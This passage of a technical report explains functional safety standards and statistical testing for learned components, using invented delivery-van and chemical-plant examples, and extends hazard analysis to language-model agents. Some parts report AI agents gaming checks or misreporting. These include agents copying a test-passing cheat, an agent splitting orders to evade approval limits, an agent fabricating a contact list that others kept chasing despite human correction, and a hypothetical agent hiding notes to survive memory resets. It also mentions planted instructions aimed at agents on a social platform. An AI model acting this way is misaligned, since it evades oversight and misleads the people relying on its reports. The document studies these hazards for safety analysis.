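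This carries over only partly, because Vaid planted the original cheat in most experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and one OpenAI model supplied about 80% of the agents. The habit did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Models also differed a great deal. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

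In ISO 26262's terms, this is a cascading failure, which needs a channel to spread. The depot has one if the operator retrains the planner on the fleet's logs. If a van cuts across a walkway and the log records a fast, successful delivery, the retrained planner may learn to send every van that way. The operator should therefore check journeys against the safety rules before adding them to the training data. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests. The team should also test agents together, with one deliberately misbehaving.

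### The case for diversity and a simple monitor

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of diversity but don't eliminate it. In Nagao and Machida's tests, two detectors from the same design family were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of different designs. Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a mixed team might contain agents that don't pass on a bad habit, although he did not test mixed teams.

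The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists ways to make redundant AI components differ, including separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. If a safety argument relies on redundant networks, the report calls for simulation to show that they have no common-cause failures.

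To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%, the team needs about 300 failures of the ordinary braking, with no case in which the scanner also fails. At one failure per 730 encounters, this takes roughly 219,000 encounters, or 15 years at the depot's fleet-wide rate of 40 a day. Each of the 300 failures would put a worker at risk. Simulation is faster, but it includes only the shared causes that somebody has modelled.

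A conventional monitor is easier to defend because it contains no trained network, so gaps in training data do not affect it, and engineers can review every rule. In the depot vans, it could be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything enters the van's stopping distance, combined with fixed limits on speed and following distance. The Indian edition also describes this arrangement, but warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it no longer offers any benefit. The monitor must also allow for the van's momentum and act before the van reaches the limit.

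*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) gives some evidence that such rules work. Its rule-based guard limits the throttle, brake and steering commands of a learned driving model. On a benchmark of unusual driving situations, the guard cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. But it acts only on the perception system's output, and it cannot generate a safe path that is missing from the driving model's output. When no permitted command remains, the car stops, so some collisions became timeouts.

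A depot monitor should therefore have its own sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for a limited exception, in which a safety layer uses some information from the learned layer. Its example is lane detection, which the vehicle needs for safe driving anyway and which does not depend on obstacle detection. The exception may save money, but both functions read the same sensors, so a dirty lens could degrade both.

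Before claiming independence, the team should list everything that the learned software and the monitor share:

| Shared item | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner window | Dust hides a worker from both | A separate sensor of another type |
| Power supply | Both computers switch off | Brakes that engage when power is lost |
| Site map | Both place the crossing in the wrong spot | A monitor that works without the map |
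| Stopping-distance figure | Both brake too late on a wet floor | A cautious fixed value, tested with a loaded van |
| Clock | Both accept old data as current | A separate timer in the monitor |
| Maintenance and updates | One mistake disables both | Different people or different days |

The monitors in the 40 vans are also copies of one another. If dust in the loading area triggers one, it may trigger all of them and cause the fleet-wide stop of event 7. The operator should test the monitors in dust, rain and low sun, and install each new version on a few vans before the rest.

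## Learned components: what the standards allow and what testing can show

If a conventional monitor meets the full ASIL D requirement, the learned software in a van can stay at QM. Many teams also want learned software to perform safety functions, for example a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. The standards allow this only under conditions that are still changing, and testing supports much weaker claims than a high integrity level requires.

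### Why a training error has no hardware failure rate

Errors that a network acquires in training are systematic, so hardware failure rates don't apply to them. Under IEC 61508's definition, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove a systematic failure. If the detector misses a loader kneeling beside a pallet, replacing its computer won't help, because the new computer runs the same network.

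*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK nuclear regulator commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, agrees that AI failures are systematic in principle. But it considers treating them as random more practical, because nobody can list the inputs that will cause them. The randomness then comes from the surroundings, which determine what the camera sees, so a measured failure rate describes the network and the depot together.

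For example, the depot's ordinary braking misses one person in 730. Suppose its detector misses one in ten kneeling people and one in 10,000 others, and 1.27% of the people it encounters are kneeling, which produces that overall rate. If the operator then introduces a new way of securing loads and the share of kneeling people rises to 5%, the detector misses about one person in 200, even though the network hasn't changed. A brake valve's failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, but not on how loaders secure boxes.

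Errors in a network are also harder to repair than errors in ordinary software, where an engineer can correct one line and check the functions that use it. As Adelard explains, changing the training data or the model can alter the network's behaviour on every input. Adding images of kneeling loaders to the training data, for example, might make the detector worse at recognising people at dusk.

The computer that runs the network does have random failures. A note in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 says that the SIL concept can apply to hardware that executes AI algorithms of any kind (IEC calls these kinds "software technology classes"). A supplier's "SIL 2" label on an AI computer may therefore cover the hardware but not what the network has learned.

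### Technology classes and usage levels

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology in safety-related systems into three classes. In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology. In class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but the team can identify additional methods for the rest. In class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

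One component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the learned model is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand can be class I throughout.

The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the depot |
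|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without making automatic decisions | A diagnostic program that reports brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates code for the braking controller |
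| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often vans come close to people |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A program on another server that forecasts parcel volumes |

The class and the level together determine what the team can do.

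| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply an additional set of requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 requires learning to finish before deployment. It allows a component to keep learning while it operates only at level D. Adelard would similarly limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate anything the system might later do.

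### Classifying the planner and the detector

The planner belongs at level C if the vans' monitors provide the protection. TR 5469's example of level C is almost exactly this case, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At the depot, a retrained planner might raise the demands on each van's backup scanner from 0.5 to 2 a year.

If the team's risk calculation relies on the planner to keep vans out of occupied crossings, the planner moves to level A1. The team can still require the planner to avoid those crossings, but it shouldn't claim any risk reduction for this. Level D would be hard to justify while people and vans share the lanes, because the planner's choice of route always affects how often the monitors have to act.

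The planner's technology class is less certain. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, engineers may struggle to build a reliable test oracle, a source of correct answers to check results against. Nobody can say which of the many possible routes for 40 vans was right. One remedy in TR 5469 is to redesign the system so that the risk no longer depends on the learned model, which in effect moves the model to level C.

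Moving the planner to level C isn't enough if it remains in class III, because that combination has no accepted methods either. But at level C the team only has to show that the planner keeps demands on the scanners below the rate the team used to set their SIL. The operator can count those demands, and would see a rise from 20 to 80 a year across the fleet as six or seven a month instead of one or two. On that basis, class II seems defensible for the frozen planner.

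The learned pedestrian detector is at level A1 because it decides when to brake. It learns from labelled images, so every test has a correct answer, and the team can argue for class II if it adds requirements for the data, the tests and the monitoring. If the detector only slows the van earlier than a conventional scanner would, and the team claims no safety benefit from this, it is at level C.

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German occupational safety institute IFA, criticised the draft of this scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* because its usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. A detector whose failure could bruise an ankle gets the same usage level, A1, as one whose failure could kill. Their description is accurate, but the omission is probably not a serious fault, because the SIL already represents the risk and the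 team has to determine it anyway.

Steimers and Bömer's objection to the technology classes is stronger. A class depends on whether functional safety standards apply to the technology, not on the features of the technology itself, yet the report was written because those standards don't deal with AI. Two assessors could therefore put the same detector in different classes, II or III, depending on how much they trust the additional methods, and class III would leave the team with no way to use it. Steimers and Bömer would rather assess properties that the report discusses elsewhere, such as how well people can understand the model and how complex its surroundings are. A depot team can record those properties next to the class so that an assessor can see the reasons for it.

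### The third edition of IEC 61508

KAN found no usable information in the second edition of IEC 61508 on how to handle AI, and expected the revision to leave the subject out too. However, the 2025 draft of Part 1 now covers it. Under the draft, the standard applies on its own to class I algorithms, and applies to class II algorithms together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't extend this to class III.

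The corresponding sentence in the draft of Part 3, on software, lists all three classes, but its grammar is too garbled to tell whether it allows class III. IEC's note there refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. The catalogue entries for the final drafts confirm that Part 4 defines three software technology classes and that Part 3 has a separate annex for the guidance on data-driven systems. They don't include the sentence that allows or excludes each class, so a team should check the published scope of Part 1 before relying on the 2025 wording.

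TS 22440 turns the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for a system that uses AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 1 is for use alongside a functional safety standard. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and covers machine learning in particular detail.

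The series is still a draft. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives application examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, as The 61508 Association expects, it could admit class II on the basis of a document that has not yet been published. Until both are published, a team with a class II detector can use TR 5469 as guidance but can't show conformity with it, because a technical report contains no requirements.

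### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for vehicles

The van comes under ISO 26262, so its developers should also use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cases where the system works as built but doesn't perform well enough. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

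It does not cover HARA, so the team still derives the safety goals under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The developers then refine those goals into requirements for the learned component and its data. They treat each dataset much like a part of the vehicle, with its own requirements, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. One annex shows how to apply STPA, and another lists gaps in ISO 26262's coverage of machine learning.

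ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument, much like a safety case, for each AI system, rather than adopting the classes and usage levels of TR 5469. The reasoning was that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee acceptable risk. This avoids the dispute over classes but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

The specification covers AI in on-board vehicle systems, so it applies to the depot's pedestrian detector but not to a planner on a server. The operator can still use its methods for the planner, provided nobody claims that the planner conforms to the specification.

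### How many failure-free hours

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the team needs a failure-free run so long that a component with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, t is about 3 × 10⁸ hours. The depot's vans together log 292,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 1,000 years. If one failure occurred during the test, it would need about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, or 1,600 years.

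The same reasoning applies to demands for a function that rarely acts. If its PFD is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing that the PFD is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. At the depot's rate of 20 demands a year, that would take 150 years.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence | Time at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 3 million hours | 10 years |
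| Under 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours | 100 years |
| Under 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 300 million hours | 1,000 years |
| PFD under 0.01 | 300 demands | 15 years |
| PFD under 0.001 | 3,000 demands | 150 years |
| PFD under 0.0005 | 6,000 demands | 300 years |

These figures also apply to conventional software, but a learned component must rely more on tests. Adelard observes that an engineer can't trace each requirement into the trained model, which removes many of the usual checks.

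The table also overstates how much evidence the depot's hours provide. Forty vans driving through the depot's first snowfall log 800 van-hours that day, but they all run the same network in the same snow, so as evidence of whether the detector works in snow, those hours are closer to one test than to 800.

If the operator retrains the planner every week, each version completes only 5,600 van-hours. A week without a failure then supports only the claim that the fleet fails less often than once every 2.3 days, which is too weak to be useful.

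### Choosing tests from the hazard analysis

The operator can push a dummy into a van's path instead of waiting for people to step in front of vans, which is slow and dangerous. At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 working days.

The dummies must resemble the people the van will meet, and TR 5469 offers four checks that tie the test data to HARA. For the pedestrian detector, the team would ask:

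1. Does every relevant hazardous event have matching data, including a loader behind a parked van?
2. Do the data cover the reasonable variations of each event, such as people who kneel, carry boxes or wear dark coats?
3. Are there enough examples of each variation, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the result stay the same when the image changes in a way that wouldn't matter to a person, such as a slightly different angle?

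The fourth check deals with a weakness that conventional equipment seldom has. Adelard warns that the output of a learned model can change abruptly between similar inputs. If a conventional scanner detects a post at 10 metres and at 12, an engineer can reasonably assume that it also does so at 11, but the same tests on a learned model don't show whether it detects the post at 11.

Kneeling people make up 1.27% of encounters, so the team would need about 236,000 randomly sampled encounters to collect 3,000 of them, which would take 16 years at the fleet's rate of 40 a day. It is better to stage 3,000 trials with kneeling dummies and weight the result by how often people kneel. The weight has to come from observing the depot, and it changes when the work there changes.

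Staged trials are harder to design for the backup scanner because it has to act only after the ordinary braking has failed, which may happen mostly in dust or low sun. The team should therefore collect the cases where the ordinary braking failed and base the scanner's trials on them.

### Simulation and prior evidence

Simulation can supply far more hours. A thousand simulated vans running at ten times real time would complete 3 × 10⁸ hours in about three and a half years, and the team can shorten this by simulating mainly dangerous situations. The team can also inject faults in simulation that would be too risky to inject on site.

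However, the result applies only to the simulated depot. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million hours, such as a reflection from a wet tarpaulin, and the detector always fails in that situation. The real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, even if the detector never fails in the simulator, and simulating more hours can't reveal the difference.

TR 5469 therefore calls for evidence about the simulator: whether it suits the purpose, what faults it can reveal, whether its program is correct, and how closely it reproduces real-world measurements. The depot team can run the same scene in the simulator and in a physical trial, for example a loaded van braking for a dummy on a wet floor, and compare when the detector responds and where the van stops. Physical trials also reveal effects that simulators tend to lack, such as small hardware delays that add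 up in a control loop.

Evidence from other sites helps when the software and the conditions are the same. If ten similar depots ran an identical frozen detector, they would together reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in about 100 years instead of 1,000. But a depot where nobody kneels adds no evidence about how well the detector recognises kneeling people.

A team can also combine test results with what it believed before the test. Suppose reviews and earlier trials make it 90% sure that a safety function has a PFD of 0.0005, and the only other possibility is 0.01. By Bayes' rule, 79 demands without a failure would raise its confidence in the lower PFD to 95%. At 20 demands a year, that would take about four years. If the other possibility were 0.002, the team would need 498 demands without a failure, or about 25 years.

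Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing, but how much depends on an assumption about how bad the function might be. The 90% could come from a long record of similar devices for a conventional scanner, but it is harder to justify for a learned detector. Adelard doubts that following good practice gives the same assurance for machine learning, because development methods are still experimental and compliance does less to prevent errors in the model.

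### Drift and retraining

Test results apply to the conditions during the test, which can later change through data drift or concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when loaders put on winter coats, a camera lens gets scratched, or a replacement camera reproduces colours differently. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, the planner may have learned to leave a certain gap between vans. If the operator then allows heavier loads, the scene looks the same, but the gap is too short for a van to stop.

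Retraining can correct both kinds of drift, but it creates a new component. After any change to the data, the model or the training process, Adelard expects extensive retesting and possibly a new hazard analysis, because nobody can predict which old errors will disappear and which new ones will arise. Keeping the old version preserves the existing evidence, but that evidence becomes less relevant as the depot changes.

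ISO/PAS 8800 treats this as part of operation, which includes field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and new validation and approval before a retrained component is redeployed. At the depot, that could mean four releases a year instead of weekly retraining. The operator would run each candidate planner alongside the current one for some weeks, without letting it control any vans, and compare their paths. This exposes obviously bad paths, but it can't show how traffic would develop under the new planner, because the vans still follow the current one.

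The operator also needs an agreed way to tell when the old evidence no longer holds. It can track the share of people who are kneeling and the monthly number of demands on the backup scanners. If either moves outside the range the team assumed, the fleet should slow down until somebody finds out why.

### When several agents learn

Each agent is part of the surroundings in which the others operate. Suppose the team has tested the pedestrian detector under a planner that mostly uses wide lanes, where people are visible from far away. A new planner then sends the vans past the loading bays, where people step out from behind pallets two metres ahead. The detector has not changed, but its measured miss rate is an average over scenes that are now uncommon.

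A detector update can also change the planner's behaviour. If a new detector makes the vans brake less often for people beside the lane, journeys past the loading bays become faster. A planner that retrains on the logs may then learn to prefer that route, which brings more people close to the vans and again changes the scenes the detector has to handle. Both updates could pass their own tests. The loaders also learn where vans usually stop and adjust where they walk.

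This shortens the useful test periods. If the operator retrains the planner and the detector four times a year each, on different dates, the depot runs eight combinations a year, averaging 36,500 van-hours each. Releasing both updates on the same day halves the number of combinations and doubles the hours for each, but makes it harder to tell which update caused a problem. The gradual rollout that protects the fleet from a faulty monitor also adds combinations, because a detector may behave differently when 35 of the vans around it still run the old version.

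Miss rates measured separately for each situation are more likely to stay valid after such changes than an overall average is. Suppose the team shows that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 in each of ten situations, including people kneeling and people stepping out from behind pallets. If a new planner changes only how often each situation occurs, the overall miss rate stays below one in 1,000. Testing this way takes about 3,000 failure-free trials in each situation, or 30,000 in total, and that overall limit is no longer assured if the planner creates an eleventh situation.

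Fixed limits outside the learned software, such as the speed limit near crossings and the minimum gap between vans, can prevent some new situations. If the team tests the detector across everything those limits permit, a new planner can't take the vans outside the tested range. The team still needs to run a trial of the combined system within that range after every release, because deadlocks and queues depend on how the agents respond to one another.

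### Keeping the learned part outside the safety function

By using a conventional monitor, the team avoids most of these difficulties because it claims no safety benefit for the learned part. Adelard expects fully autonomous AI systems to be limited for the foreseeable future to uses without safety significance, or to places where external constraints keep their behaviour within safe bounds. The depot's planner is fully autonomous in this sense because it plans actions for many connected vehicles with little human oversight.

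Monitors differ in what they watch, and each type misses something.

| What the monitor watches | Possible version in a van | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The input to the learned part | A check for camera images unlike the training data | An ordinary-looking image that the network still gets wrong |
| The output of the learned part | A limit on the speed and sharpness of turns in each path | A smooth, slow path that leads into a person |
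| The state of the van | Braking when the clear distance ahead gets too short | A van that blocks a fire exit without hitting anything |

For the main safety goal, that a van shall not drive into a person, the last type is the most useful. With speed v, reaction time r and braking deceleration a, the clear distance must be at least:

v × r + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 25 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 m/s² on a wet floor, the stopping distance is 1.4 + 8.0 = 9.4 metres. At 6 km/h it is 0.8 metres. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly four metres in the time a van travelling at 25 km/h takes to react and stop, so the monitor has to cover a wide strip on each side of the lane. Beside a loading bay, people are often in that strip.

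In practice, the vans therefore have to drive slowly near people. A 100-metre stretch takes 60 seconds at 6 km/h and 14 seconds at full speed. A van that drives such a stretch six times an hour loses nearly 8% of its working time, possibly more than the learned planner saves. The operator should compare the two before buying the planner.

Retraining the planner doesn't change the monitor, so the evidence for the monitor's design remains valid, although the operator still has to check the demand rate.

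The monitor also protects only against hazards that it can detect from one van. A path that sends a van into a queue across the ambulance route looks harmless until the queue has formed, as do many plans that involve several agents. Preventing these hazards requires site-wide rules, such as a limit on how many vans may enter a lane, and somebody has to derive each rule from the hazard list.

### When perception itself is learned

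A laser scanner can protect people in the depot without recognising them, because stopping the van for any object is acceptable there. This doesn't work on a public road, where a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres just to brake at 3 m/s², and other drivers would run into it if it stopped for every plastic bag. A scanner that covers only one horizontal plane can also miss a person lying on the floor. In such cases the vehicle has to recognise people, which today usually requires a learned detector at level A1.

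A team can first try to make recognition easier. The depot operator could require vests with markers that a simple sensor can read, or install fixed sensors at the crossings. Neither would detect a visitor who is in the middle of a lane without a vest, so a learned detector may still have to cover that case.

The detector can have a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images and slows the van when it finds one. If each van checks ten images a second, a false alarm rate of one in a million images gives about 29 unnecessary slowdowns a day across the fleet, which is probably acceptable. The harder problem is that a network can be confident and wrong, as TR 5469 warns, so its confidence score is weak evidence. If the monitor is also a network, the team has to show that it doesn't share the detector's errors.

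A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the detector, so it can reveal that the detector recognises loaders by their orange vests. This is useful for finding a fault, but explaining a few decisions doesn't establish that the others are safe.

Regulators and engineering bodies don't rule out learned safety functions. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) accepts that AI development methods differ greatly from those in conventional standards, and proposes alternative safety arguments, to be used with caution where the consequences could be severe. In UK nuclear work, a computer-based safety system needs evidence of excellent development and an independent assessment. Adelard expects AI systems to face the same two requirements and to have difficulty meeting either.

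Adelard also describes a comparative argument, in which a team may accept a hazard from the AI if the AI prevents larger ones and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a site's conventional scanner misses one person in 200 because many people there are crouching, and a learned detector that replaces it misses one in 2,000. The detector reduces the risk tenfold even though nobody could show that it meets SIL 4. The comparison has to use the same people in the same conditions. It also leaves out the option of keeping both sensors, which the team should examine first.

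If the team does put the detector in the safety function, it has to repeat the 30,000 trials by situation every time the detector is retrained. At 100 trials a day, they take 300 days. Quarterly releases would therefore require far more test vans or heavy reliance on simulation. Without either, the operator would have to freeze the detector for years and keep the depot within the conditions in which the detector was tested.

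## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that reads instructions and documents, plans what to do, and acts by calling tools such as a database or a purchasing system. The depot operator could freeze a pedestrian detector and test it in ten known situations, but an agent that takes requests in ordinary language has no fixed list of situations to test, because its users can ask for almost anything.

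In a second invented example, three such agents run maintenance at a chemical plant. The ordering agent buys parts. The approval agent checks each order and job plan against the plant's rules. The scheduling agent sets dates and tells crews which equipment is ready to work on. Engineers send the agents 50 requests a day, and a human maintenance planner can stop or reverse the agents' actions.

### Listing functions when requests are open-ended

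HARA starts from a list of functions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that assessors of general-purpose agents have to approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage. The usual answer is to restrict an agent's actions until they fit a conventional assessment, which also makes the agent less useful. They also raise the possibility of approving each plan the agent makes instead of approving the agent once.

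At the plant, listing the agents' tools gives a shorter list than listing the requests they might receive. If the three agents can issue ten commands between them, such as placing an order or postponing a job, checking each against STPA's four kinds of unsafe command takes 40 entries. The requests then become the contexts in which a command could be dangerous. This works only while the tools are specific. If an agent can run any program or open any web page, the list is open-ended again, so the plant should allow only named services.

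Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have the same problem. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate safety requirements for them with a language model. The program splits an instruction into its elements and looks up the physical properties of each in rules that experts wrote. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", the rules link the child to sudden sideways movement and the delivery to a need for stability. The model then works out how up to three such factors could combine. In this example, the robot could brake hard for the child and spill the soup, scalding him.

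In the second stage, the model receives this hazard, the relevant parts of ISO 13482 (the standard for personal care robots), and the robot's hardware limits. In the soup example, it produces a requirement to limit deceleration when the robot carries something hot.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people scored a blind sample of 108 scenarios from three methods. ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10 for uncovering rare risks, and the same model without help averaged 6.4. Prompting the model to reason through the physics step by step scored only 5.3 because it produced repetitive text that reviewers called "correct nonsense", including one answer that described the risk of slipping six times.

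The individual scores varied widely. The evidence for the finished requirements is weaker because only another language model scored them, giving ARGOS 8.0 and the unaided model 7.4. Chen and colleagues found that such a judge rated the hazard scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did. The scores also measure how good each scenario is, so they don't show how many hazards the method missed. Chen and colleagues intend the method to assist experts rather than replace them.

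A version for the plant would need rules about equipment and commands. It is routine for a job to be urgent, to involve an acid line, or to need a gasket that is out of stock. When all three are true, the ordering agent could buy a substitute gasket that the acid dissolves.

### How agents fail together, within and across companies

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, covers agents that one organisation controls. It describes six types of failure, which work well as prompts for a hazard search.

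| Type of failure | Possible case at the plant |
|---|---|
| An error passes down the chain | The ordering agent misreads a quantity, and the scheduling agent books crews to match |
| Agents misunderstand each other | One agent reports a pump as "stopped", and another takes this to mean that it is safe to open |
| Agents built on the same model share a blind spot | The ordering and approval agents both accept the wrong gasket |
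| Agents conform to one another | The approval agent drops a correct objection because the other two agree |
| An agent misjudges what another knows | The scheduling agent doesn't mention that a line carries acid |
| Agents have conflicting goals | The ordering agent splits a purchase to stay under the approval limit |

The 2025 report illustrates most of these with invented cases. In one, an inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because anything over $10,000 needs approval. The 2026 report adds a real incident from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people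 repeatedly told them there was no list. At the plant, an empty inspection record could mislead the agents in the same way.

The 2026 report also covers agents that meet across company boundaries, where each company has less power to prevent a failure.

| Arrangement | Failures that become more important | Who can act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Misunderstandings and spreading errors | The organisation can require structured messages and check authority again at each step |
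| Several organisations share a set of rules | Deceptive bargaining, price collusion, overuse of a shared resource | The members can agree on the meaning of terms, cooling-off periods and joint tests |
| No common authority | Poisoned tools, one agent posing as many | Each organisation can limit its own agents, but the rest takes collective action |

The plant could stop fitting the first row without anyone noticing. If a supplier starts using its own agent to answer enquiries, the plant's analysis no longer covers every agent involved. The two agents might then interpret "delivered" differently, one as "at the gate" and the other as "inspected and in the store".

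Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls but don't measure how much each one reduces the risk. A plant can use the two reports to find hazards, but not to calculate how much safer a control would make it.

### What STPA finds inside AI companies

AI companies use agents for their own research, sometimes with access to the code meant to restrain them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined one such hypothetical company, where an agent of unknown trustworthiness works with secret code. He listed six losses: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the company's ability to operate. He also drew on a list of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

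In one scenario, security staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because a research deadline takes priority and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the model would not reveal this failure. In another scenario, the agent hides notes in files it is allowed to edit so that they survive a memory reset.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyzes coding agents at a generic AI developer that the researchers reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks an early description of a system for missing controllers and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) models how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident.

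STECA produced about 50 findings. In four cases, the documents described a control action but not who carries it out, and one of these actions was pausing or restricting a model. A named officer could allow a model's internal use before an audit was complete, but the documents didn't identify anyone who could withdraw that permission. The companies may have filled these gaps internally without publishing the details.

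The researchers used FRAM to find ways that sound controls can weaken. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The plant's planner could make the same mistake after reading "equivalent gasket, in stock" at the top of an order. Several safeguards can also weaken at once, as exceptions to access rules accumulate while staff remove alerts that seldom reveal a problem.

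Neither study gives a probability for any of these events. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. The other researchers refused even to rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". Both studies show that STPA can identify plausible hazards for such agents, but neither tested whether those hazards occur in practice or how many hazards another method would have found.

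### A severity scale for money, data and lost production

ISO 26262's severity classes cover only injuries, so they apply to a crew member's acid burns but not to a leaked drawing or a wasted payment. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues leaves each organisation to define severity, because severity depends so much on the use case. The plant could write its own scale; the limits here are invented.

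| Class | Money lost | Information disclosed | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Under $100,000 | Internal details of little use to outsiders | Under a day |
| S2 | $100,000 to $5 million | Confidential designs or customer data | A day to a month |
| S3 | Over $5 million | Details that would help someone attack the plant | Over a month |

An accountant can defend the first and last columns. The middle column is harder to defend because the damage from a leak depends on who reads the information and what they do with it years later. Some losses have no obvious unit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists people losing control over the company's infrastructure as a loss, and it is unclear how many dollars or days that should equal.

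Putting both kinds of harm on one scale also implies that a $5 million loss is as bad as a death, so the plant should keep separate lists for injuries and other losses. If leaked information could help somebody cause a toxic release, the release belongs on the injury list as a separate event.

### Exposure follows requests and permissions

Share of operating time is a poor measure for an agent that finishes a task in seconds, because the agent may spend only 0.1% of its time sending documents to suppliers and still do so every day. The plant should instead count how often each situation arises. Its purchasing and maintenance records already contain many of these counts.

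The counts are valid only for the access the agents had at the time. Giving the ordering agent permission to read the engineering archive immediately creates new situations, even if the model doesn't change. Removing that permission eliminates those situations, because an agent that can't open the drawings can't send them to anyone.

Outsiders can also create dangerous situations on purpose. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. An attacker will look for an unusual request that makes an agent fail and then send it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary work offers no protection. The plant should therefore use E4 for any situation an outsider can cause by sending a message.

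### Noticing and reversing an action in time

For a van, controllability depends on whether people can get out of the way. For a language-model agent, it depends on whether a person can undo an action before the harm is done:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < time until the action causes harm or becomes irreversible

Suppose a supplier ships parts two hours after receiving an order. If the planner checks new orders every hour, takes up to ten minutes to decide and needs five minutes to cancel, she can stop a bad order within 75 minutes, before the parts ship. Emailed drawings leave the plant immediately, so a later review cannot recall them. The public documents that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws on suggest that about 30 minutes pass between the end of an AI developer's agent session and human review. That may be soon enough to stop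 a code change from reaching customers, but not to stop a leak.

Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period before a transaction between companies becomes final, because the first company can't reverse it alone afterwards. A two-hour delay on outgoing documents would give the planner time to stop the email. The plant can count that delay only once, either in the controllability class or as a safeguard.

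The planner's performance is easier to measure than a loader's reactions. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. At the usual thresholds, catching 90% would support C2 and catching 99% would support C1. The test must use a normal workload, because a planner who caught every planted error at 50 requests would have to skim at 200. At five minutes each, 50 requests take just over four hours to review, and 200 would take almost 17.

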